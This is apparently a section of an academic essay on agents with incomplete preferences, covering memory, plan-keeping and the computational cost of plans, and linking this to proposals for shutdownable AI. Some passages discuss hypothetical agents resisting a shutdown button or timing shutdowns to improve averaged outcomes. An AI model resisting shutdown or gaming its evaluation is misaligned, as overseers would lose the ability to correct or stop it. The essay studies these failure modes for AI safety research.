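Petersen's results are theorems, and Broome, Chang and Andreou argue from examples, so their work doesn't show how often agents drift in practice. To find out, researchers could put trained agents in an environment like the mule's and vary the distance to the goals. If the distance doubles, an agent that sticks to its choice should take roughly twice as long, and one that chooses afresh at every step should take roughly four times as long. The change in time would be easier to interpret than a count of reversals, because some reversals are harmless.

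The experimenter would first have to use the small-improvement test to check that the agent has a preference gap. She would also need runs with only one goal, because an agent that wanders in those runs is bad at finding its way. A comparison agent with complete preferences and similar skill would show how much of the delay comes from the gaps. The conditions most worth varying are whether late arrival lowers the agent's reward, whether the run ends on arrival, how far ahead the agent can plan, and whether work on one goal undoes work on the other. If DSM describes the agent well, lowering the reward for late arrival should bring its time close to the minimum when both goals are within its planning horizon, and should help much less when they are not.

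Such an experiment would show when drift happens, but how common it is also depends on what real tasks are like. To find out, someone would have to examine records of agents doing long jobs, such as writing software over several days, and measure how much finished work they throw away when they change approach without having learned anything new.

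## How much must the agent remember, and what must it commit to?

A mule that follows DSM doesn't turn back after its first step towards the hay, because it has already ruled out reaching the water late. A mule that starts the day at that spot has the same preferences and options, but it may go either way. So an agent with preferential gaps sometimes needs to know how it reached its present situation in order to tell what to do.

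Max Harms, an AI alignment researcher, has an example in which the past matters even more. In Kay's terms, it is the sweetening tree spread over two days: if she passes up the six-day holiday on Monday, she chooses on Tuesday between the course and a seven-day one. Now add a Sunday on which she turned something down:

- If she turned down an improved course (B+), the ordinary course is worse than something she could have had, so on Tuesday she must take the seven-day holiday.
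- If she turned down an offer that would have led to an eight-day holiday (A++), the seven-day holiday is worse than something she could have had, so on Tuesday she must take the course.

Monday and Tuesday look exactly the same in both cases, but they call for opposite choices.

### Decision-tree separability

Gustafsson thinks Sunday is irrelevant, because under Decision-Tree Separability only the options still open count. In the souring tree, if Kay ends up with five days, he says she should regret her first choice, because that is where she gave up six days. At the second choice, she only turned down a course that she doesn't prefer to what she got.

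He also considers whether Kay could use her past choices through forward induction, in which an agent assumes that its earlier choices were rational and chooses accordingly. Kay would reason that swapping her booking made sense only if she went on to keep the course, so she should keep it. Gustafsson replies that, by the second choice, she has no reason to care whether the first one was rational.

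Gustafsson's agent can remember everything and use whatever it has learnt about the world, for instance that the travel agent's brochures exaggerate, but it can't count a lost option as a reason for choosing one way or the other. So the forum writer Dalcy isn't quite right to complain in *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* that separability amounts to assuming that agents have no memory. But an agent with no memory must obey separability, so anyone who wants to build an agent that violates it has to decide what the agent should store.

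### Plans, declined options and tie-breaking rules

One solution is to store the plan. When Kay swaps her booking for the course, she writes "keep the course" on paper and follows the note when the next offer comes. She needn't remember the six-day holiday. If chance events lie ahead, she has to write down what to do after each one, so the note can be long. It gets shorter as she goes, because she can cross out what she has done and what can no longer happen.

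Another solution is to store the best options the agent has declined. In *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Thornley proves that this policy never makes the agent act against a preference if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has declined A and must now choose between B and C. If B is worse than A, the policy forbids B and leaves C. Choosing C would go against a preference only if C were worse than B. But then both options would be worse than A, and an agent that could foresee this would not have declined A. To follow the policy, the agent must also remember A, which isn't among the stated assumptions.

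Thornley's later Caprice Rule implies this policy and a second one, that the agent shouldn't settle for an option if a better one will be available later. The second policy requires foresight but no memory.

The last solution is a fixed rule for breaking ties. Kay could always put holidays before courses when she has no preference. She then needs no record of the past, even in Harms's example. If the improved course is on offer on Sunday, she declines it because she plans to take the seven days, and she takes them on Tuesday. If eight days are on offer, she accepts them on Sunday and never reaches Monday's choice. An agent that follows a fixed ranking and knows what is coming can infer from reaching a choice that it has given up nothing it ranks above the best option ahead.

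The rule has to be consistent, though. If it favoured the course over six days and five days over the course, it could lead Kay into the loss. A tie-breaking rule that picks a winner from every pair, keeps all her strict preferences and never cycles is a completion of her preferences. This solution therefore saves memory by filling the gaps in her preferences, at least as far as her behaviour shows. Kay could toss a coin once to decide which ranking to follow, but then she would have to remember how the coin landed.

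### Adding memory to the state

Engineers usually model repeated choice as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. The current state contains everything that affects what happens next, so an agent that maximises expected total reward gains nothing by consulting its past. An agent with preferential gaps can gain from consulting its past, but a designer can include the agent's memory in the state so that the current state is again all it needs.

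Leave chance aside for a moment. Let s be the ordinary state, p the agent's plan and D its list of declined options.

| What the agent stores | Extended state | What changes after each step |
|---|---|---|
| Its plan | (s, p) | It deletes the step it has taken |
| The best declined options | (s, D) | It adds the outcomes that have gone out of reach, then prunes the list |
| A fixed ranking | s | Nothing |

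An agent that keeps a list may aim for an outcome only if nothing on the list, and nothing still within reach, is better. Kay's list is empty when she starts the souring tree. Once she has swapped, it contains the six-day holiday, which rules out five days and leaves the course. (Some algorithms for problems with several objectives similarly track a target while they act.)

She can delete a declined option from the list if it is worse than another declined option, because the better one rules out everything the worse one would. After turning down five holidays and three courses, she needs to remember only the longest holiday and the best course. She can also delete any option that isn't better than anything she can still choose. When only courses are left, she can forget about holidays.

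The length of the list depends on the agent's preferences. If a million declined options were scored at random on ten incomparable measures, about 103,000 entries would remain after pruning. Thornley's proposed agents need at most one entry for each possible shutdown time, as long as they know when each option ends in shutdown.

When chance events are involved, a list of declined outcomes is no longer enough. Gillen's agent may keep running after bad luck if it would always have kept running after good luck. If it would sometimes have shut down after good luck, it must shut down after bad luck, because a plan that moved those shutdowns to the unlucky cases would have been better on Petersen's way of comparing gambles. The easiest way for the agent to take account of what it would have done is to store its plan, which can be as short as "shut down after bad luck".

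### What forgetting costs

If Kay swaps the six-day holiday for the course and then forgets that she ever had the holiday, nothing stops her from swapping the course for a slightly worse holiday. If she keeps forgetting, she can repeat this loop, losing one unit in every round, even if she follows DSM perfectly between lapses. Bales and colleagues describe the same loop.

How fast she loses money depends on how often she forgets. Suppose a trader makes her one offer a day. When she has a holiday, he offers her the course. When she has the course, he offers her the last holiday she gave up, with one dollar less spending money. She accepts whatever her rule permits, and each night she loses her record with probability f. The trader needs one day to move her from the holiday to the course and an average of 1/f days to move her back, so on average she loses a dollar every 1 + 1/f days.

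| Chance of forgetting each night | Average days per dollar lost | Approximate loss in 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | $500 |
| 0.1 | 11 | $91 |
| 0.01 | 101 | $10 |
| 0.001 | 1,001 | $1 |

These figures assume a trader who is always there to take advantage, so they are close to a worst case. But they show that a lapse rate that hardly matters over ten offers can lead to large losses over ten thousand. If Kay knows that she forgets, she can refuse the first swap as a precaution, but Gustafsson's four-offer tree shows that precaution can also leave an agent paying for what it could have kept.

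Harms examines what happens if an agent is unsure of its own history. In the souring tree, Kay can safely refuse the five-day holiday, since refusing leaves her no worse off by her own preferences even if she was never offered six days. In the Sunday example she has no safe choice, because one possible history requires the holiday and the other requires the course. A false record is dangerous for the same reason. Anyone who can convince Kay that she turned down eight days on Sunday can steer her towards the course, even if she really turned down the improved course.

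Artificial agents can forget in several ways. A language model may lose its record when a task involves more text than the model can take in at once, or when a summary of its earlier work leaves the record out. An agent may also start a new session with only its trained preferences.

Copies of an agent can produce the same loss even if none of them forgets anything. If one copy swaps Kay's holiday for the course and another, unaware of the swap, trades the course for five days of holiday, Kay has lost a day. Giving each copy its own plan doesn't help, because one may be pursuing the course and the other a holiday. The copies need a shared plan or an up-to-date shared list. Copies with the same fixed ranking need neither, which may tempt a designer to give them such a ranking.

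A successor that inherits the preferences but not the record is in the same position as an agent that has just forgotten it. Suppose an outgoing agent has given up six days for the course and expects its successor to accept five days unless it leaves a note. Its present preferences alone give it no reason to write the note, since it has no preference between the course and five days. DSM does give it a reason, because the rule excluded five days at the start. So an agent that follows DSM should pass on its record, at least when it loses nothing by doing so.

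### Harms and Thornley on Monday and Sunday

Harms thinks the agent in the Sunday example wasn't really lacking preferences, so he doesn't conclude from it that gaps are unworkable. Thornley says that the agent has no preference between two options and then gives it a rule for choosing between them, which Harms calls "a bait-and-switch". In his view, an agent's preferences are just the way it chooses.

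Thornley answers that an agent may choose an option only as a step towards something else. Suppose that an agent with complete preferences can keep six days on Monday or swap them for five, and that it can get seven on Tuesday only if it swaps. It will swap, so on Harms's definition it would seem to prefer five days to six, which is plainly wrong. Thornley also points out that an agent may reliably choose one option without being willing to give anything up to make that option more likely, and this willingness is what matters for shutdown.

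Harms then suggests describing each outcome together with the alternatives the agent gave up. "Six days, having turned down seven" is worse than "the course, having turned down seven", because only in the first case did Kay give up something better of the same kind. He argues that describing outcomes this way effectively gives the agent complete preferences over whole histories, though he grants that many details would need filling in.

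Adding the past to the outcomes works much like adding it to the state and can describe the same behaviour, but it doesn't complete the preferences by itself. In the sweetening tree, "the course, having turned down six or seven days" and "seven days, having turned down six days or the course" both pass Harms's test, because neither involves giving up something better of the same kind. Kay still has no preference between them, and a slightly better course wouldn't give her one. The details that Harms leaves open would have to supply the missing preference. Thornley replies that anyone can make any agent satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory by redescribing what it cares about, and that the more complicated preferences this produces may be harder to train reliably.

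Harms and Thornley also disagreed about which principle the agent violates. Harms had compared its behaviour to giving up independence from unused alternatives, the idea that a choice between two options shouldn't depend on what else is on the menu. Thornley says the agent gives up only Decision-Tree Separability, because its choices depend on what was on an earlier menu. Thornley thinks it might be hard to train an agent to keep violating the menu principle or the Independence axiom for gambles, but doesn't expect this difficulty with separability. Harms remarks that the agent's choices on Monday depend on its memory of Sunday, and Thornley replies that this may be "kinda weird" but doesn't seem difficult to create.

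Thornley gives no experiment to support this, but part of it is plausible. An agent that can see a log of its past choices can learn to respond to the log, whereas an agent that sees only the current state can't, whatever rewards it gets. It is less clear that training would produce the right violation, in which the agent uses lost options only to settle choices on which it has no preference. If a trainer rewards Kay for refusing five days after she has given up six, she may instead learn never to go back to holidays once she has given one up. With that habit, she would pass the souring tree but fail Harms's first case, where she gives up six days on Monday and should take seven on Tuesday.

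### McClennen's and Gauthier's resolute choosers

A stored plan is useless unless the agent carries it out. The philosophers Edward McClennen and David Gauthier both defended resolute choice, but they differ on how an agent carries out a plan it would now rather drop. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resoluteness and attributes one of the main ones to McClennen and another to Gauthier.

The predictor with transparent boxes shows the difference. Suppose Kay planned to leave the small sum behind and can now see both sums in front of her. Gauthier's Kay still prefers to take both, but leaves the small sum because that was the plan. McClennen's Kay changes her preferences when she adopts the plan, so by now she prefers to leave the small sum. (McClennen isn't always clear about this. Gustafsson also credits him with a version in which Kay's ordinary preferences stay the same and she has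 a further preference for being steadfast.)

Gustafsson's objection to Gauthier's version is that preferences should already reflect everything Kay cares about, so if she prefers, all things considered, to take both sums, it is irrational not to. Gauthier can say that having the plan has made her better off. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason to adopt the plan, but that Kay is no longer choosing whether to adopt it.

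He objects to McClennen's version that if an agent has to change its preferences to escape a money pump, something was wrong with the original ones. The same reasoning, applied to gaps in preferences, supports much of Wentworth's position. If Kay comes to prefer the course to five days when she adopts her plan, she has filled a gap.

According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, McClennen justifies sticking to a plan on the grounds that the agent can defend it both when planning and when acting. Coordinating choices over time saves scarce resources, which the agent values at both times. For example, an agent that can trust itself needn't pay someone to hold it to its plan. This is a good argument for being the kind of agent that keeps to plans, but it is weaker at Kay's second choice in the souring tree, where she has nothing left to save by refusing five days.

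Kay doesn't need either philosopher's version in that tree, because her plan never conflicts with her preferences there. It is enough for her to follow the plan unless she prefers not to, which Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach. He doesn't think rationality requires even this, because he sees nothing irrational in departing from a plan when one has no preference for keeping to it.

The three kinds of agent would behave differently in other situations:

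| Agent | When it has no preference between the plan and departing from it | When departing looks better apart from the plan | Will it pay a little to protect the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Keeps to the plan | Departs | Its preferences give it no reason to |
| Gauthier's | Keeps to the plan | Keeps to the plan, against its preference | Only if the plan says so |
| McClennen's | Comes to prefer the plan, and keeps to it | Comes to prefer the plan, and keeps to it | Yes, if the new preference is strong enough |

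The last column matters most for shutdown. Commenting on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth worried that an agent whose plan leaves the button unpressed would stop its operators from pressing it. The worry is reasonable for McClennen's chooser, which now prefers the button unpressed and may give something up to keep it that way. A conservative agent has no such preference. It might still resist if resistance was part of its original plan, but it gains no new motive from the plan. Designers who want gaps for the sake of shutdown should therefore prefer the conservative kind, even though it gives up its plan in the predictor case.

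### What makes the agent keep to its plan

Calling an agent resolute doesn't explain why it sticks to its plan. The same question arises for DSM, because an agent with a perfect record of the options it declined may still ignore that record. A person might stick to a plan because of habit, pride or a promise to a friend. For an artificial agent, there are two main possible explanations.

A designer could put the plan in a separate program that carries out each step and doesn't let the rest of the system reconsider. Gustafsson discusses a version of resoluteness in which adopting a plan removes the ability to depart from it. He finds this implausible for people, who can still change their minds, but a machine can be built that way. He also objects that binding oneself is an extra option, which belongs in the decision tree and may have a downside. A designer who accepts that downside once,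 before the agent faces any choices, needn't worry much about this objection. But such an agent can't deliberately abandon a plan that has stopped making sense.

Alternatively, training could reward the agent for keeping to its plans. This is more flexible, but the designer can't tell from the reward what the agent has learnt. It may have learnt to use plans to break ties, to prefer whatever it has planned, or to repeat its last action.

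To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to vary the agent's history while keeping its present options the same. She could offer it a choice between the course and five days, sometimes after it has given up six days and sometimes with no earlier offer. If it picks five days about half the time without the earlier offer but never in ten trials after giving up six days, luck is an unlikely explanation. An agent that ignored its history and tossed a fair coin would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of avoiding five days in all ten trials.

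Harms's pair of histories is a harder test, because an agent that has only learnt to avoid holidays will fail it. The experimenter must let the agent make Sunday's choice itself and should check whether it sometimes goes on to Monday in both histories. An agent with a fixed ranking and enough foresight never goes on to Monday in both, because it always accepts one of the two Sunday offers.

Further tests would show what kind of commitment the agent has. If it keeps to its plan when its other preferences favour departing from it, it isn't conservative. If it also pays small sums to protect the plan in cases the plan doesn't cover, it has probably come to prefer what it planned. The experimenter could repeat the trials with longer delays, in unfamiliar trees, and with the agent's notes erased or altered. If the agent writes down a plan and behaves the same way after someone changes the note,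 it isn't using the note to decide what to do.

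## Can the required plans be computed?

An agent has to find a plan before it can keep to one. DSM and resolute choice both compare whole plans, and all but small problems have far too many plans to list.

### Two billion plans for five rounds

Suppose that in each of T rounds Kay chooses between two options, and then a coin lands heads or tails. Her plan needs one decision for the first round, two for the second (one for each way the first coin can land), four for the third, and so on. That makes 2^T − 1 decisions with two possibilities each, so the number of plans is

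2^(2^T − 1).

| Rounds | Plans | Choice points in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 128 | 21 |
| 5 | 2^31, or about 2.1 billion | 341 |
| 10 | about 9 × 10^307 | 349,525 |

An agent with complete preferences can use dynamic programming instead of listing the plans. It begins with the last round, finds the better option at each choice point and records that option's expected value. It then treats these values as the outcomes of the round before, and repeats the process until it reaches the start. Five rounds take 341 comparisons, or fewer if different histories lead to the same situation, because the agent evaluates each situation only once.

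The method relies on Bellman's principle that, from any point on, the rest of a best plan is itself a best plan. The principle holds for expected value because the values of what follows if a coin lands heads and if it lands tails are weighted by their probabilities and added. A better choice after heads therefore raises the total, whatever the agent would do after tails.

### One coin and two identical menus

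When an agent has several value functions, its best choice if a coin lands heads can depend on what it plans to do if the coin lands tails. Suppose Kay again has ten days, which she can spend entirely at the beach, entirely painting, or on a split trip with four days of each. A coin toss decides whether she travels in June (heads) or September (tails), and she has the same three options in either month. Here are the expected days of beach and painting under each of her nine plans.

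| | Beach after tails | Painting after tails | Split trip after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach after heads | (10, 0) | (5, 5) | (7, 2) |
| Painting after heads | (5, 5) | (0, 10) | (2, 7) |
| Split trip after heads | (7, 2) | (2, 7) | (4, 4) |

The split trip is undominated on either menu. But taking it both times gives (4, 4), which is dominated by the (5, 5) from going to the beach after heads and painting after tails. The other eight of the nine plans are undominated.

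DSM therefore rules out that plan before the toss and permits the other eight. Suppose the coin then lands heads. The split trip passes clause (a), because nothing else on the menu beats it, but whether it passes clause (b) depends on what Kay would have done after tails. She may take the split trip if she would have painted, but not if she would have taken the split trip then too. Like Gillen's agent, she has to know what she would have done in a situation that can no longer arise. If she makes no plan until the coin has landed, she sees only one menu and may take the split trip whichever way it lands.

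Someone who rejects Petersen's way of comparing gambles might deny that two split trips are a mistake. Neither of the principles compared in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* rules them out, because Kay doesn't prefer ten days of either activity to the split trip. But over a longer horizon, the same mistake can occur without a gamble. If Kay has the three options this summer and again next summer, two split trips give her eight days of each activity for certain, while spending one summer on each activity gives her ten days of each.

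### Jaffray's substitutes for Bellman's principle

Jaffray (1998), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, traces Bellman's principle to two properties of expected utility. One is dynamic consistency, meaning the agent's original plan still looks best to it at every later point. The other is separability, meaning the best plan from any point on doesn't depend on the rest of the decision tree. An agent that departs from expected utility may have to give up one of them, and Jaffray shows what happens if it keeps only separability.

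His agent has a single utility function but dislikes unknown probabilities. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. With $1 in place of Jaffray's arbitrarily small sum, the agent can choose between:

- a bet that pays $1 for certain, plus $100 if a coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow;
- waiting to see the coin, and then betting either on red for $100, or on black (after heads) or yellow (after tails) for $100 plus a certain $2.

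If the agent waits and bets on black after heads and yellow after tails, it gets $1 more than the first bet pays, whatever happens. Before the toss, its chance of winning is known to be one third, because the toss averages the chances of black and yellow. But once the coin lands heads, the chance of black could be anything from zero to two thirds, and the agent would rather bet on red, whose chance is known to be one third. A sophisticated agent foresees this, so it takes the first bet and gives up a guaranteed $1.

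A resolute agent would wait and then bet on black. But it would choose black after heads because it would have chosen yellow after tails, so it has given up separability, and Bellman's principle no longer applies. It would have to compare all its plans directly, which Jaffray thinks may be impossible even in medium-sized problems. He proposes three procedures that need less computation, in which the agent at different times acts like a series of cooperating people.

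In *justifiable choice*, the agent commits to taking only steps that belong to at least one undominated plan. It finds some undominated plans by assigning probabilities to the possible events in various ways and running ordinary dynamic programming for each assignment. It then deletes every step that appears in none of these plans and works backwards through what remains. This protects the agent from money pumps and from paying to avoid information, but Jaffray constructs a decision tree in which the agent still ends up with a dominated plan.

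Kay's two value functions give a simpler example. Suppose she flips a coin. If it lands heads, she can choose ten days at the beach or one day of painting. If it lands tails, she can choose one day at the beach or ten days of painting. Always choosing the beach and always choosing painting are both undominated plans, so every option is justifiable. But Kay may then paint for one day after heads and go to the beach for one day after tails. This gives her an average of half a day of each, while the opposite choices would give her an average of five days of each.

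*Unlimited cooperation* prevents this by keeping plans whole. The agent again generates undominated plans, but as it works backwards it may combine a step only with a continuation that follows it in one of those plans. At each point it picks the combination it likes best, so it always finishes with an undominated plan. This takes one run of dynamic programming for each set of probabilities, plus the comparisons between the results. The agent may miss good plans that it didn't generate, and it may later have to carry out a step that it strongly dislikes.

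Under *limited cooperation*, the agent at each point refuses any continuation that is more than a fixed amount worse than the best one it could count on. Jaffray considers this more realistic, but the procedure can fail because there may be no plan the agent would accept at every point.

### Working backwards with lists of plans

Huntley and Troffaes (2011) show in *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* that an agent without a complete ranking can often work backwards if it keeps a list of plans at each point instead of a single best one. At the last choices, it deletes only the plans its rule forbids. At a chance event, it forms every combination of plans from the lists that follow, then applies the rule again. At an earlier choice, it pools the lists and applies the rule to the pooled list. In the coin example, Kay keeps all three options on both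 menus, forms nine combinations and deletes one.

They prove that this always gives the same result as comparing all the plans at once if and only if the rule satisfies four conditions. In rough terms:

- If two plans are the same in every case that is still possible, the rule accepts both or neither, at least where this could affect the final list.
- Deleting unacceptable plans doesn't change which of the others are acceptable.
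- A plan that is unacceptable in a small set stays unacceptable when the set grows.
- If a plan is unacceptable after some event, it stays unacceptable as part of a larger plan that also covers what happens otherwise.

Maximality and E-admissibility satisfy all four conditions. The last one holds for Kay because, if heads is possible, replacing an option after heads with one that is better on every value function makes the whole plan better on every function too.

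Strong maximality fails the second condition when preferences aren't transitive. Suppose Bradley's teacher can give the prize to Carol now or choose later between Ann and Bob. Working backwards, she rules out Bob because Ann is better, and then finds no reason to rule out Carol. The problem doesn't arise for an agent with transitive preferences.

Huntley and Troffaes also study a stronger property, subtree perfectness, which is close to Gustafsson's Decision-Tree Separability. A rule has this property if solving a subtree by itself always gives the same answer as solving the larger tree and looking at that part of the solution. Only rules based on a complete ranking can have it. Their counterexample has the same structure as Kay's souring tree, where the five-day holiday is acceptable when the second choice is considered by itself but is not part of any acceptable plan for the whole tree.

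Maximality keeps half of the property. What remains of an undominated plan is always undominated in the smaller tree, but a plan can be undominated there without being part of an undominated plan for the whole tree. So if Kay follows a plan from her final list, she never reaches a point where she prefers to depart from it, and Jaffray's worry about unwilling cooperation doesn't apply to her.

But she does need the list, because a note of which options are allowed on each menu wouldn't tell her which combinations are forbidden. In the coin example, all three options are allowed on both menus, and only one combination is forbidden. If something unexpected happens, she may also have to go back to the larger tree. *Identifying subtree perfectness in decision trees* (2012) lists this among the disadvantages of giving up the stronger property, since an agent with that property can forget everything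 except the part of the tree it is now in.

In *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, the computer scientists Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010) study the same problem for agents with one utility function and a range of possible probabilities. They regard resolute choice as a brute-force method that an agent with limited resources can't use in general. For maximality and E-admissibility this limitation hardly matters, because working backwards with lists leads to the same strategies as resolute choice.

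Planning one step at a time can fail under other rules. One such rule picks the option whose worst expected value is highest. If Kay applies it to her two value functions, she takes the split trip on each menu, because its worst score is four and the others' is zero. Before the toss, though, the rule ranks a plan worth (5, 5) above two split trips. Kikuti and colleagues give an example with the same structure, adapted from the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld. The rule ranks all the options on every menu, so completeness alone doesn't make it safe to plan one step at a time.

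The lists can become very long. If a chance event leads to three choices with two acceptable plans each, the agent has to form eight combinations. Combining two lists of 100 plans gives 10,000. In the worst case, the agent can't delete any plans, and after five rounds its list contains all 2.1 billion.

Checking the lists also takes computation when probabilities are uncertain. With n plans, Kikuti and colleagues' algorithm for maximality solves up to n² − n optimisation problems, because it compares the plans in pairs. E-admissibility is the stricter rule, but checking it requires solving only n problems, one for each plan. Each problem can be hard, but it is much easier if the limits on each event's probability don't depend on the probabilities of other events.

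### Sets of value vectors

An agent can greatly reduce the work of planning by storing what its plans achieve instead of the plans themselves. Multi-objective planning usually does this by giving each plan a vector of values, one for each objective. The agent must first know how many objectives there are. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, shows that, under standard axioms without completeness, a convex set of expected utility functions represents the agent's preferences. Such a set usually contains infinitely many functions, but if it has a finite number of corners, the agent has to check only the functions at those corners. For instance, when Kay values the painting course at between three and nine days of holiday, two functions are enough, one for each end of the range.

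Let V(s) be the set of undominated vectors that the agent can achieve from situation s. Working backwards, it calculates V(s) as follows:

1. Take an action a and note its immediate reward vector, r(s, a).
2. For each situation s′ that might come next, pick a vector v(s′) from V(s′).
3. Add them up, weighting by probability: r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).
4. Repeat for every action and every way of picking the vectors.
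5. Delete the dominated results. The rest are V(s).

Suppose Kay has ten summers, with the same three options in each. She then has 3^10 = 59,049 possible plans. Two split trips are always worse than one summer of each activity, so an undominated plan contains at most one split trip. The order of the summers doesn't affect the totals, so only 21 undominated vectors remain. Wilson and Marinescu, in *An axiomatic framework for influence diagram computation with partially ordered preferences*, reduce computation in a similar way for influence diagrams, a more compact way of drawing decision problems. Their algorithm processes one variable at a time and finds all the maximal expected values, treating equivalent ones as the same.

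The calculation assumes that value adds up step by step, but it doesn't always. Kay might care about finishing a painting before she goes to the beach, and no single day's reward captures that. Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024), in *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*, start from a partial ordering of goals that unfold over time. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* starts from a partial ordering of whole courses of events and studies how it relates to rewards that depend only on the present state. If the rewards depend on the past, the agent has to include the relevant part of the past in its state, so it has more states to plan for.

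### Following a target

Once the agent has the vectors, it picks one and must act to achieve it. Pareto Q-learning, an algorithm that learns by trial and error, stores an average immediate reward for each action in each state, along with a set of undominated vectors for what may follow. It chooses a target vector at the start and takes an action that can achieve it. It then subtracts the immediate reward from the target and looks for the remainder among the next state's vectors. For example, if Kay has two summers and a target of (14, 4), she might take the split trip first, subtract its reward of (4, 4), and go to the beach for the remaining (10, 0).

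Chance makes this harder. In the coin example, the target (5, 5) is the average of (10, 0) after heads and (0, 10) after tails, so when the coin lands heads, Kay's target has to become (10, 0). If she instead picks the option closest to (5, 5), she takes the split trip after either result, which is the one plan she should have avoided. So she must store what each target becomes after each possible event.

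She must also be able to tell the events apart. Methods such as *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022), which learns a set of undominated policies and lets a person choose one afterwards, use only deterministic policies that depend on the current state. This is sensible for the paper's example of managing a hydroelectric plant, where nobody wants a random policy. But if a programmer treats June and September as one state because their menus are identical, the policy has to make the same choice in both. It then can't achieve (5, 5), and two split trips become undominated. The state must therefore include the result of the coin toss, even though it doesn't affect what Kay can do next.

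### Hard cases and approximate fronts

In some problems, storing vectors saves nothing. Suppose Kay has one free day in the first round, two in the second, four in the third and so on, and spends all of each round's days on one of two activities. Every plan gives a different total, and none dominates another because the total number of days is fixed. After twenty rounds there are 1,048,576 undominated vectors.

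Finding even one plan with particular values can be hard. If the blocks have arbitrary lengths, Kay can spend at least half her days on each activity exactly when the lengths can be divided into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether they can is the partition problem, which is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem is easy when the numbers are small, because there are few possible totals. Twenty blocks of at most ten days each, for example, have at most 201. Randomising makes it easier still. If Kay tosses a coin for every block, she spends half her days on each activity on average. More generally, when an agent can randomise and cares only about expected totals, it can answer questions of this kind by linear programming, which is fast if the number of states is manageable.

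Planners therefore often settle for an approximate front, a smaller set of vectors that comes close to the undominated ones. One method is to divide the possible values into narrow bands and keep the best vector in each. If both measures range from one to a million and each band is 1 per cent wide, Kay needs at most about 1,400 vectors. But if she rounds at every step, the errors build up, so to stay within 1 per cent over twenty steps she needs bands a twentieth as wide. That raises the limit to about 28,000 vectors, and a third measure raises it to about 770 million.

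*Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL* (2025) presents a method for agents that learn by trial and error, and it also does not try to find the full set. The usual substitute is to solve a series of single-objective problems, each weighting the objectives differently, but searching through all the weights is impractical. The 2025 method instead adjusts a policy in directions that improve all the objectives, until no small change improves them all. Every undominated policy meets this condition, but some dominated ones may too, because reaching a better policy could require a large change.

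Approximation can also bring back the mistake that DSM is meant to prevent. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) distinguishes undominated policies from weakly optimal ones, for which no alternative is better on every objective. Kay's five-day holiday is weakly optimal compared with the six-day one because neither includes any painting. A planner that stops at weak optimality could therefore let her go from six days to five through a series of swaps. A tolerance has a similar effect, since Kay can't tell the two holidays apart if she ignores differences of up to 20 per cent.

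### Drawing one set of weights

The solution that requires the least computation is to draw a weight for each value function, add the weighted functions and maximise the sum by ordinary dynamic programming. For five rounds this again takes 341 comparisons, and it needs no lists, targets or record of what might have happened after tails. If all the weights are above zero, the plan is sure to be undominated, since a plan that dominated it would have a higher weighted total.

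This method cannot find some plans. In the coin example, it never picks the beach after heads and the split trip after tails, which gives (7, 2), because no weighting makes that plan best. It can pick a plan worth (5, 5) only if the two weights are exactly equal, and even then that plan ties with the extreme plans. An agent that draws its weights at random will almost certainly spend all ten days on one activity, whichever way the coin lands.

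Drawing the weights at random can also be a mistake. In the earlier case, heads offers ten days of beach or one of painting, and tails offers ten days of painting or one of beach. If Kay draws the beach's weight uniformly between 0 and 1 and gives painting the rest, she has a 9/11 chance of getting the plan worth (5, 5), meaning five expected days of beach and five of painting. Otherwise she gets (5.5, 0) or (0, 5.5). Her average over the draws is about 4.6 days of each, so if she counts the draw as part of her plan, choosing (5, 5) directly dominates it.

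Critics of incomplete preferences would say that such an agent has completed its preferences, since it now maximises a single function and a small improvement to one of two tied options settles its choice. This matters for shutdown because, as Petersen explains in the discussion under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Thornley's proposal needs an agent that doesn't mind moving probability between courses of events with different shutdown times. An agent with fixed weights will usually mind, and may give something up to move it. Wentworth and Gillen therefore have a further argument, since the agent with complete preferences takes much less computation to run.

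Thornley can reply that his agents also maximise one quantity, a weighted average over runs of different lengths. But ordinary dynamic programming works for that quantity only if the agent can't affect when shutdown comes. If it can, its choices determine which runs count towards the average for each length, so the value of a choice after bad luck depends on what the agent would have done after good luck. Gillen's agent changed these averages in its favour by shutting down whenever it was unlucky.

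A designer who doesn't want to draw weights could ask the decision maker about them. In *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems*, Benabbou and Perny start with partly known utilities, work out which policies might be best, and ask the decision maker questions to narrow them down. This works well when she has a definite preference that the planner doesn't know. If she has no definite preference, she either can't answer or forms one by answering.

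### Looking only a few steps ahead

In a large problem, even these methods have to stop looking ahead at some point. But under certainty, nobody can force a loss on a Suzumura-consistent agent that follows strong maximality, however short-sighted the agent is. Petersen notes that the proof doesn't rely on foresight.

An agent needs either foresight or a record of its past choices to avoid losses that its preferences permit but don't require. Suppose Kay sees only her next choice. A record still lets her refuse the five days in the souring tree, but in the sweetening tree she may take the six days because she doesn't know that going on would lead to seven. So a short-sighted agent with a record can often avoid ending up with something worse than it already had, but it will miss gains it can't foresee. It may also reach a point where every remaining option is worse than something it gave up,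 and then the record can only show that it made a mistake.

How much an agent loses by short-sighted planning depends on how its choices combine. Suppose Kay has the three options in each of twelve summers and plans the summers in blocks, ignoring earlier blocks. DSM permits at most one split trip per block.

| Summers in each block | Most split trips she may take | Days of each activity she may lose |
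|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 |
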